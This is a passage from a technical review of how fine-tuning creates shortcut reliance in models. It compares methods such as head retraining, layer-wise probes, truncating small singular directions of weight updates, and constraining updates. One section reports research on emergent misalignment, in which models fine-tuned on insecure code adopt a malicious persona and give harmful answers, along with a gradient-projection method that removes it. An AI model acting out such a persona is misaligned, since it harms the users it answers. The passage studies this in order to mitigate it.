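A linear head on pretrained BERT's final representation predicted the NLI label barely better than the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Fine-tuning made both the label and the cue easier to decode, with a much larger gain for the label. The pretrained model may have held some of the relevant information at other token positions or in a form that a linear head can't use.

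Pretraining was still necessary. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was 26.0%, and a new head raised it only to 45.4%. A head could decode the negation cue from the same model with 94.9% accuracy. The layers below the head had learned the cue but very little of the task. Retraining the head therefore fixes a model only if the layers below it have already learned the core feature.

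Izmailov and colleagues also fitted new heads to models trained with group DRO. The CivilComments figures here use four groups (toxic or neutral, with or without a mention of any identity), so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training | MNLI: original head | MNLI: new head | CivilComments: original head | CivilComments: new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.5% | 72.6% | 61.0% | 78.8% |
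| Group DRO, stopped early | 73.5% | 73.3% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

With new heads, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same accuracy. The paper concludes that group DRO works by improving the last layer and does little for the features below. The results support this conclusion as far as decodability goes, because the core feature was about as easy to decode after either kind of training.

These results are weaker evidence about which layers group DRO changed. If group DRO halved the size of the cue in the final representation and left the head unchanged, the model would rely on the cue half as much, but a new head could extract the same information as before by doubling a weight. The simplified model has the same ambiguity, since either layer 3 or layer 10 could double the effect of overlap. Locating the change would require freezing layers while group DRO is running.

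Image models show how much the result depends on the dataset. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background predicts the type of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had features for the birds despite seeing no counterexamples in training. Most of those features came from pretraining, since Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% by fitting a head on balanced data to a pretrained network that had never trained on Waterbirds. On MNLI, pretrained BERT reached only 37.4% in the same test.

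Sometimes no balanced set exists. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain as treatment, and networks learn to detect the drain. The collection has no known images of healthy patients with drains, so Izmailov and colleagues had to fit the new head to unbalanced held-out data. The worst-group AUROC (the chance of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one) rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

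### Classifiers on earlier layers of image models

Is the final representation the best place to attach a new classifier? Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained image networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's representation $r_l(x)$,

$$\text{ILC}_l(x) = W_l\, r_l(x) + b_l,$$

then kept the earlier layer that did best on validation data from the shifted distribution. They compared it with a new classifier on the last layer. The networks were mostly ResNets, which are convolutional, and vision transformers. The datasets included coloured digits, Waterbirds and two versions of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender predicts hair colour. Others tested added noise or changes of style, which are not spurious correlations.

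In one experiment, they trained the classifiers only on the original biased data. These are the worst-group accuracies for ResNets:

| Dataset | Classifier on the last layer | Classifier on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (several cues) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Uselis and Oh used data from the shifted distribution to choose the layer and the training settings, although they call this setting "zero-shot". The method therefore still needs some data in which the shortcut fails, but only for selection.

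An earlier layer can show a gain of this kind even when the last layer still contains the core feature. On Waterbirds, training the classifiers on plenty of shifted data removed the advantage, with the last layer reaching 93.9% and the one before it 94.0%. Both layers contained the information, but classifiers trained on biased examples learned different things from them. That difference has more to do with which features a classifier uses than with which features a layer stores. On coloured digits and MultiCelebA, earlier layers kept advantages of 16.8 and 6.3 points, respectively, even with plenty of shifted data, so the last layer had probably lost some information in those cases.

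Uselis and Oh's explanation involves memorisation. For each group, they compared the distances between training and test images with the distances among training images. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the two differed most for minority groups in the last layer. The network may have memorised the few minority images in its training data and given them representations unlike those of new minority images. A classifier fitted to the memorised images would then learn little that helps on new ones. This would also explain why Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results by retraining the head on held-out data than on the training data.

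The benefit was small for vision transformers, the models in this study related to BERT and GPT. With plenty of shifted data, the best earlier layer beat the last by 1.1 points on coloured digits and 1.3 on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but was 0.2 points worse on noisy CIFAR-100 images. Gains this small could partly come from picking the highest of several scores.

The probes of Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux allow a rough comparison with text models. In BERT-large, neither of the last two layers was consistently better on HANS, and below layer 20 the probes did little better than chance. Moving the classifier halfway down BERT-large, as works for some ResNets, would remove the shortcut but also leave the model unable to do the task.

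### How a random head changes the layers below it

Retraining the head leaves the pretrained features alone, while full fine-tuning changes them at the same time as it trains a head that starts out random. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed mathematically how this can do damage. Their model predicts $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ stands for the pretrained layers and $v$ for the head. With training inputs $X$ and targets $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

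$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ never occurs in the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient leaves the features of $u$ unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of unfamiliar ones, and a single head then has to fit both.

In a small invented example, each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the feature learned in pretraining is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, so the ideal head multiplies the feature by $v = 2$. Every training input has $x_2 = 0$.

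If we freeze the feature and train only the head, $v$ becomes 2 and the model is right everywhere. If we start at $v = 0$ and train the feature and the head together in very small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ grow while $b_2$ stays at 1. The quantity $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$, whose product is 2. The model is then right on every training input, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

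The remedy is to train the head first, with the rest frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the error is already zero when full fine-tuning begins, so nothing moves. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifts between image datasets, such as from sketches to photographs:

| Training | Average accuracy on images like the training data | Average accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
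| Everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The representations also moved as the theory predicts. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images slightly further than those of shifted images (0.0188 against 0.0167). Training the head first reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size.

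This theory covers a different failure from the one in HANS or the actor-name reviews. Like the theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it concerns inputs that contain something new, while most counterexamples only recombine familiar features. A head trained first on biased data would learn the shortcut from the start, and the theory gives no reason to expect later fine-tuning on the same data to remove it.

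BERT meets the theory's main condition because its classification head is random when fine-tuning begins. Random heads may have contributed to the wide spread of HANS scores across the hundred runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen, but the order of the training examples also varied between runs. A model can also learn a shortcut without a random head, as GPT-2 did when it learned to rely on actors' names.

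### Clean and skewed data for different layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested more directly which layers carry a spurious correlation. They trained some layers of an image network on data with the correlation ("skewed") and the others on data without it ("clean"). One cue was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. The digit matched the class in nearly all skewed images and was random in the clean ones. The other cues were the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA.

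They divided each of four architectures into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5. Block 5 is the linear head. Simply moving blocks between two finished networks would break both, because each block adapts to its neighbours during training. They therefore trained the networks in parallel:

1. Start two copies of the same network. The first will train only on clean data, and the second will contain a mixture of blocks.
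2. At each step, draw a batch of clean images and make the skewed version of the same batch.
3. Update the first network on the clean batch, and the chosen blocks of the second on the skewed batch.
4. Copy the remaining blocks of the second network from the first.

The chosen blocks thus learn from skewed data while adapting to neighbouring blocks trained on clean data. Swapping the two kinds of data makes the chosen blocks learn from clean data while adapting to neighbours trained on skewed data.

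Two measures follow. Write $\text{er}$ for the error rate on clean test images, and $E$ for the set of blocks under study. *Encoding* is the part of the damage that disappears when $E$ comes from the clean network and the other blocks train on skewed data around it:

$$\text{enc}(E) = \text{er}(\text{all skewed}) - \text{er}(E \text{ clean, rest skewed}).$$

*Forgetting* is the damage that remains when $E$ comes from the skewed network and the other blocks train on clean data around it:

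$$\text{fgt}(E) = \text{er}(E \text{ skewed, rest clean}) - \text{er}(\text{all clean}).$$

Tsoy and Konstantinov divide both by the total damage, $\text{er}(\text{all skewed}) - \text{er}(\text{all clean})$. This difference compares two models on one test set, unlike a robustness gap.

The results for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, show what the measures mean in practice. With the digit cue, its error rate was 3.4% after clean training and 17.5% after skewed training. The reported percentages imply these approximate error rates for the mixtures:

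| Blocks trained on clean data | Blocks trained on skewed data | Which blocks adapt to the others | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | The skewed ones | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | The clean one | 6.2% |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | The skewed ones | 17.5% |

Keeping the first three blocks clean removed about 80% of the damage. Training only the head on clean data, on top of five blocks trained on skewed data, removed about the same amount. Someone who ran only the first experiment could conclude that the shortcut was near the input, while someone who ran only the second could conclude that it was in the head.

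The last two rows divide clean and skewed data between the head and the layers below it in the same way, but have opposite results. A head trained on clean data helps if it can adapt to the representation below it. If the head instead comes from a clean network and the layers below train on skewed data, those layers learn to pass the cue to the head in a form that affects the answer. Retraining the head therefore works after fine-tuning, but starting with a clean head may do little to prevent reliance on the cue during fine-tuning on biased data.

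### Early encoding, late forgetting

To find where encoding happens, Tsoy and Konstantinov added one block at a time to the clean part, starting from the input, and recorded how much each addition contributed. The table gives the block with the largest contribution and its share:

| Cue | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the corner | Block 1 (40.3%) | Block 3 (45.6%) | Block 3 (72.3%) | Block 3 (67.6%) |
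| Background | Block 2 (30.3%) | Block 4 (35.4%) | Block 3 (51.6%) | Block 3 (62.4%) |
| Gender | Block 4 (58.9%) | Block 4 (64.5%) | Block 4 (60.0%) | Block 4 (59.4%) |

Encoding, which the paper describes as mostly shallow, is shallow only relative to forgetting. Encoding of gender peaked in the last block before the head in all four architectures. The digit is a simpler visual pattern than a person's gender, so earlier layers may be enough to detect it. Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding took place.

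The head accounted for the largest share of forgetting in all twelve combinations, from 67% to 88%. "Forgetting" is a misleading name here, because a linear head has no features of its own to forget. The large share means that a head trained on clean data would remove most of the damage, so the layers below must have kept most of the core feature, which agrees with the results of head retraining. The remaining 12% to 33% came mostly from the block just below the head, where some information about the core feature became harder to use.

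No single block held the whole shortcut. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained one block on skewed data with the digit cue and let the other five adapt on clean data, the block caused at most 10% of the full damage, and usually under 3%. When they instead kept one block clean and trained the others on skewed data, the clean block removed up to 76% of the damage. These reductions overlapped, adding up to about 150% across the six blocks in DeiT-Ti. A clean block at any of several positions can interrupt the path from cue to label, so a large reduction from one block does not show that the shortcut is located only there.

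The measures only partly predicted how well remedies worked. Tsoy and Konstantinov raised or lowered the learning rate threefold in one or two blocks and regressed the improvement on encoding, forgetting and a few related terms. The regressions explained 36% of the variation for higher learning rates and 54% for lower ones. They explained 32% for freezing all but one block, and 7% or less for changes in weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layers separately for each dataset and architecture, which seems right given how much the location of encoding varied between cues.

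### What a test on text would need

Only the head-retraining experiments included text, and the only language models they tested were BERT and DeBERTa. The comparisons of earlier layers, the test of feature distortion and the mixtures of clean and skewed blocks all used image models. Their findings about depth may not apply to language models, and not only because the number of layers differs.

A digit in the corner of an image is a local pattern, so a block near the input can detect it without comparing distant parts of the image. Word overlap isn't local, so a language model can't encode it until an attention head has compared the sentences. A planted name or date is more local, like the digit. The actor-name circuit in GPT-2 begins at layer 0 and ends near the output, but patching only identifies the components a trained model uses. It doesn't show which layers would have to be trained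 on biased reviews for the shortcut to form.

Tsoy and Konstantinov's design could test that directly. Each biased review would need a clean version with the same text and a randomly assigned name, and GPT-2's layers would replace the image blocks. Clean versions would be much harder to make for word overlap.

Head retraining is harder to apply to newer, generative models. BERT's classification head serves one task, so replacing it affects nothing else. A generative model usually answers through its unembedding matrix, which it uses for every word it writes, so retraining that matrix on a balanced classification set could change unrelated outputs. Adding a separate head avoids this but corrects only that head's answers, and the text the model generates can still follow the shortcut.

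## What the change in the weights shows

Training layers on different data shows which of them can remove a shortcut, but not how fine-tuning changed the weights. The weight update $\Delta W$ is exactly that change. Its size alone doesn't identify the shortcut, so researchers have begun to split the update into parts and test each one separately.

### Splitting an update into directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

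$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are directions in the layer's input, all at right angles to each other, and the $u_i$ are directions in its output. For an input vector $h$, the fine-tuned matrix gives

$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}}\,h = W_{\text{pretrained}}\,h + \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,u_i.$$

Each term takes the part of $h$ that lies along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$.

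Suppose an update has two directions, with singular values 3 and 0.5, where $v_1 = u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = u_2 = (0, 1)$. Fine-tuning then adds $(3, 0)$ to the response to the input $(1, 0)$, and $(0, 0.5)$ to the response to $(0, 1)$. If we drop the second direction, the response to $(0, 1)$ returns exactly to its pretrained value, while $(1, 0)$ keeps its fine-tuned response.

A direction with a small singular value can still have a large effect. For the input $(1, 10)$, the second direction adds 5 to the output and the first adds only 3. Later layers may also amplify one direction more than another. The singular values alone therefore can't show which directions matter for a shortcut, but removing some directions and running the model can test this.

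### Removing the small directions

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, did this with the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned all the weights on four datasets with natural shortcuts. In CivilComments, the cue is a mention of an identity group. In the other three, it is the word overlap between premise and hypothesis (MNLI), between two questions that may be paraphrases (QQP), or between a claim and its evidence (FEVER).

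They kept only the largest singular directions of each weight matrix's update and did no further training. They varied the share kept from 90% down to 5%. They measured the robustness gap against the groups where the shortcut fails. For each model and dataset, they report the largest reduction in this gap with an accuracy loss of less than 2 points.

The gap shrank in all 12 combinations, by 23% (Gemma on MNLI) to 68% (Qwen2.5-0.5B on CivilComments). It shrank by more than 30% in 11 of them. Keeping only 5% to 20% of the directions worked best, and the 7B model did best at the lower end of that range.

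The results better support a largest reduction of about 3× on CivilComments than the "up to 5×" given in the abstract. The 68% reduction in the results table leaves 32% of the gap, whereas a fivefold reduction would leave 20%. The plotted curve for the same model also falls to about 0.3 of the original gap.

Sun and Troitskii also call the method label-free. Truncation itself uses no labels, but they chose how much to keep by measuring the gap, which requires knowing which examples contain the cue. They also appear to have made this choice on the same data they used to report the result, which would make the reductions look somewhat larger than they would be on new data.

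"Under 2 points of accuracy loss" refers to an average over balanced groups. Suppose a model scores 91% where the shortcut holds and 71% where it fails, for an average of 81% and a gap of 20 points. If the gap shrinks to 6 points while the average stays at 81%, the scores become 84% and 78%, so the model has lost 7 points where the shortcut holds and gained 7 where it fails. Any method that removes a useful cue can cause this kind of loss. Switching off GPT-2's label heads, for example, lowered accuracy on reviews where an actor's name was a helpful cue.

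### Controls and a planted marker

Sun and Troitskii also kept only the smallest directions, or a random selection, to check that the order of the directions matters. On CivilComments, keeping the smallest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and random selections fell in between. They conclude that a simpler update alone doesn't explain why truncation works.

They then compared truncation with LoRA, which limits the rank during training instead of afterwards. At ranks from 16 to 256 on CivilComments, LoRA models mostly had gaps close to those of fully fine-tuned models. Some low-rank models had smaller gaps but were also less accurate. Truncation gave a smaller gap at the same accuracy in all three models, though its advantage shrank as the models got larger. Limiting the rank during training therefore doesn't prevent a shortcut, which agrees with the experiments on planted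 tokens under LoRA.

Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning puts the task mostly in the large directions and the shortcut mostly in the small ones. They tested where this should break down by adding a marker to the start of every negative film review in a training set, and to no positive ones. In the test set, half the reviews of each class had the marker. These are approximate results for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

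| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 51% | 83 points |
| Fine-tuned, largest 5% of directions kept | 87% | 4 points |
| Before fine-tuning | 88% | 0 points |

Here accuracy rose as the gap fell, and both ended close to the original model's values. Sun and Troitskii argue that the model had only the marker to learn during fine-tuning, so truncation could only undo the fine-tuning. This slightly overstates the case, since the text of the reviews also predicted the labels. But the original model could already classify most reviews, and the marker predicted every label, so fine-tuning gave the model little incentive to learn to classify the rest from their text.

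Removing the smallest 80% of directions reduced the gap by only about 24%, so most of this shortcut remained. Shortcuts therefore don't always depend on the small directions.

### Selective removal or a weaker update

Truncation might reduce the gap on the natural datasets without selectively removing the shortcut. Suppose the pretrained model uses the core feature to add 2 to the correct label's score and ignores the cue. Fine-tuning adds another 1 for the core feature and 4 for whichever label the cue favours. On a counterexample, the correct label scores 3 and the wrong label scores 4, so the model is wrong. If we halve the whole update, the scores become 2.5 and 2, and the model is right. Halving shrinks the update equally in every direction, so it would correct the model even if the task and the shortcut used the same directions.

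Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that their reductions may come from selective removal, a partial return to the original model, or both, and they did not measure the share of each. Their spectra make a partial return plausible. In the MLP layers they examined, the largest 73% to 78% of the directions held 90% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared singular values), so the largest 20% can hold at most about 70%. The best truncations therefore discarded at least about 30% of the energy, and the marker experiment shows that keeping only 5% of the directions can nearly restore the original model.

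The random control doesn't settle this, because a random 20% of the directions contains less of the update than the largest 20%. A better control would scale the whole update down to the same total size as the truncated update. If scaling reduced the gap as much at the same accuracy, there would be no reason to think the shortcut sits in particular directions.

The results also reveal little about which layers carry the spurious correlation. Each matrix has its own singular directions, but the main experiments truncated all the matrices at once. In an exploratory test, Sun and Troitskii truncated only the attention weights, the MLPs, the first half of the layers or the second half, keeping 20% of the directions in that part. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on CivilComments, truncating either the MLPs or the second half achieved much of the reduction from truncating every matrix. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same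 dataset, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B on MNLI, no single part did. They don't claim that the location is the same across models and datasets, and they did not test individual layers.

### When the unwanted trait is in the largest direction

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) places the spurious part of an update at the opposite end of the list. The paper studies traits that all the training examples share, such as the persona of a malicious programmer in a dataset of insecure code. Models fine-tuned on such code can give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

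Their argument relies on the update being roughly the sum of the gradients from all the examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the task has ten directions, each pushed one unit by 100 examples. If every example also pushes one unit along the trait's direction, the totals are 1,000 for the trait and 100 for each task direction. The trait then has the largest singular value, although no single example pushed harder for it than for the task. If only 30 examples had the trait, its total would be 30 and its singular value would be the smallest.

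Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a general version. Let $u_S$ and $v_S$ be the trait's output and input directions, $\bar\alpha_S$ the average strength of its gradient, and $\mu_T$ the average task gradient, spread about equally over $r_T$ directions. Let $m = |u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|$ measure how well the largest singular directions of the update match the trait's directions, with 1 for a perfect match. Then

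$$m \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{r_T}}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F}{\bar\alpha_S} - \varepsilon_N,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and $\varepsilon_N$ is a noise term that shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. In the example with 1,000 examples, $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F \approx 0.32$, $\bar\alpha_S = 1$ and $r_T = 10$, so the bound is 0.8 before the noise term. The theorem assumes that the trait's gradient is much stronger than the task's and always points the same way. When this is false, the bound can say nothing.

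They used the result to change the training. First they fine-tuned a model normally with LoRA and found the largest singular direction of each update. Then they started again and removed the part of each gradient $g$ that lay along that direction:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1v_1^\top\rangle\, u_1v_1^\top.$$

Blocking one direction per matrix removed all the measured misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and kept 98% of the task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. If the trait had been spread over many directions, blocking one per matrix should have had much less effect.

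These results conflict less directly with those on CivilComments than they seem to. A persona is a trait of the text the model learns to write, not a cue in its input. The training method also differed (LoRA instead of full fine-tuning), and the trait was present in every example, whereas natural cues are rarer and less reliable. The planted marker, which predicted every label, also survived in the large directions. A cue's place in the list may therefore depend on how consistently the training data reinforce it. To test this, one could plant the same cue in 1%, 10% and 100% of the examples and check which directions carry it each time.

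### Keeping the update small

If weakening the whole update is enough to reduce a shortcut, limiting the update's size during training should help too. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, after examining how fine-tuning affects the words that serve as cues.

They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing *book* was positive and every one containing *movie* was negative. In a dataset of online comments called Jigsaw, every training comment containing *people* was toxic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each dataset, then gave it single words and averaged its last-layer vectors to find which words had the most similar representations:

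| Word | Nearest words before | Nearest words after |
|---|---|---|
| *movie* | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
| *book* | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |

The *spurious score* measures this change using a classifier trained on unfiltered data. The classifier predicts the probability of one class for the 100 nearest neighbours a word had before fine-tuning and the 100 it had after, and the score is the average change. For *movie*, it was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. For *film*, which was not a cue, it was 0.03 both times. Fine-tuning on the filtered reviews therefore changed the representation of *movie* without changing that of its near-synonym *film* in the same way.

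The same thing happened with cues that nobody planted. In a set of film reviews where 92% of those mentioning Spielberg were positive, fine-tuning moved his name away from similar surnames and toward words such as *exquisite*. The score is only moderately accurate at finding unknown cues. Human annotators agreed that 50% to 60% of the ten highest-scoring words in each dataset were spurious.

Chew and colleagues measured only the last layer, just below the classification head, so their evidence is narrower than their conclusion that cue words lose their meaning in fine-tuning. A model that labels the single word *movie* as negative will probably give it a final vector like those of other negative words, whatever the earlier layers still represent. The word's nearest neighbours therefore reflect the result of the shortcut but do not show which layer changed.

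They then tried several ways of limiting the change. One adds a penalty when a token's output vector moves away from its pretrained version. Another penalises changes to the parameters,

$$\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{i}^{0})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the pretrained value of parameter $i$. For a weight matrix, this is the sum of the squared singular values of $\Delta W$, so the penalty limits the size of the update without singling out any direction. The most restrictive methods freeze the pretrained weights and train only a classification head, with or without additional prompt vectors.

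The table gives accuracy on test data filtered like the training data and on unfiltered examples that contain at least one cue word. The gap is the difference between them, in points:

| Training | Amazon: filtered | Amazon: unfiltered | Amazon: gap | Jigsaw: unfiltered | Jigsaw: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 42.4 | 50.3% | 36.2 |
| Head only | 89.5% | 77.3% | 12.2 | 70.3% | 5.0 |
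| Outputs constrained | 92.9% | 85.7% | 7.2 | 73.4% | 5.5 |
| Parameters constrained | 95.3% | 91.3% | 4.0 | 80.9% | 3.9 |
| Prompt vectors and head | 94.2% | 92.9% | 1.3 | 78.2% | 4.3 |
| Normal, then a new head on unfiltered data | 93.4% | 88.9% | 4.5 | 78.0% | 7.9 |
| Unfiltered data throughout | 94.8% | 95.6% | −0.8 | 82.2% | 3.0 |

Constraining the parameters removed about nine tenths of the gap on both datasets and lowered the score on the filtered data by less than 2 points. This makes it more plausible that truncation works partly by weakening the update. The result isn't proof, because a penalty during training also changes what the model learns, while truncation only removes parts of a finished update. Keeping the pretrained features may also help partly because it avoids feature distortion, although that theory concerns unfamiliar inputs.

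The results with the new head also suggest that the representations had not lost the meaning of the text. The new head raised accuracy on unfiltered Amazon reviews to 88.9%, so the final representation still contained most of the information about sentiment, even though *movie* now resembled *disappointing*. Training only a head on the biased data still left a 12-point gap, so a model can learn part of the shortcut without changing its pretrained layers.

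### Naming cues from a classifier's weights

The spurious score tests words one at a time by running the model. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, instead compare a classifier's weights with the representations of possible cues. Their method, BEE, needs no counterexamples:

1. Take a frozen embedding model $M$ that turns texts and short phrases into vectors in the same space.
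2. Add a linear classifier with one weight vector $w_k$ per class. Start each at the embedding of the class name, such as "offensive", and train the classifier on the dataset.
3. Extract common words and phrases from the data, and use a language model and a dictionary of word relations to discard any that belong to a class by definition.
4. Score each remaining concept $c$ by how much closer it is to one class than to the class it resembles least:

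$$s_{k}(c) = w_k^\top M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top M(c).$$

5. Keep the concepts with the highest scores, up to the point where the sorted scores level off.

During training, a weight vector moves from the class name towards whatever predicts the class, including spurious cues. But the score uses the final weights, not how much they changed, so a concept that already resembled the word "offensive" can score highly even if training didn't move the classifier towards it.

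On CivilComments, the highest-scoring concepts for "offensive" were *hypocrisy*, *troll*, *silly* and *hate*. For "non-offensive", they included *allowing*, *work* and *made*. None of the seven concepts listed for "offensive" names an identity group, although identity mentions are the known cue in this dataset. It is debatable whether *troll* is spurious, since calling someone a troll can be offensive. The results depend on step 3 to separate spurious concepts from genuine ones.

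To test the concepts, Păduraru and colleagues removed all the groups that contradicted the correlation from the training data, then added a penalty that pushed the class weights to be equally similar to each flagged concept. On CivilComments, this raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6% to 31.3% and average accuracy from 49.9% to 57.5%. The same penalty with random concepts reached only 19.1% and 50.8%, so the choice of concepts mattered. Group DRO barely changed worst-group accuracy (18.7%), as expected, because the training data had no counterexamples to reweight.

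In another test, adding the flagged concepts to the prompts of a classifier not trained on the dataset raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 33.1% to 53.2% but lowered average accuracy from 80.2% to 71.0%.

All these text results come from frozen embeddings, where only the linear classifier can change, so they can't show at what depth full fine-tuning would store a cue. Păduraru and colleagues claim that the cues persist after full fine-tuning, but their evidence is from image models. A linear classifier on CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, associated firemen with the class "fire truck". It recognised a peafowl in all of 1,000 generated images, but in only 5.3% of images that also showed firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the images with firemen "fire truck".

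They then gave the same images to networks that others had trained on ImageNet, the dataset used to train the classifier. Accuracy with firemen present fell to 30.1% for one ResNet-50 but only to 80.1% for another, and some large vision transformers stayed above 99%. None of these networks was a fully fine-tuned version of the CLIP classifier, so the comparison shows that models trained on the same data can share a weakness, but not that a cue persists when the layers below a probe start to change. The published comparison also reports only accuracy on the correct class, so some of the errors may come from having a second subject in the image rather than from a link to fire trucks. Testing the claim on text would require fine-tuning every layer of the text model on CivilComments, adding words such as *hypocrisy* to harmless comments, and counting how many it then labels offensive.
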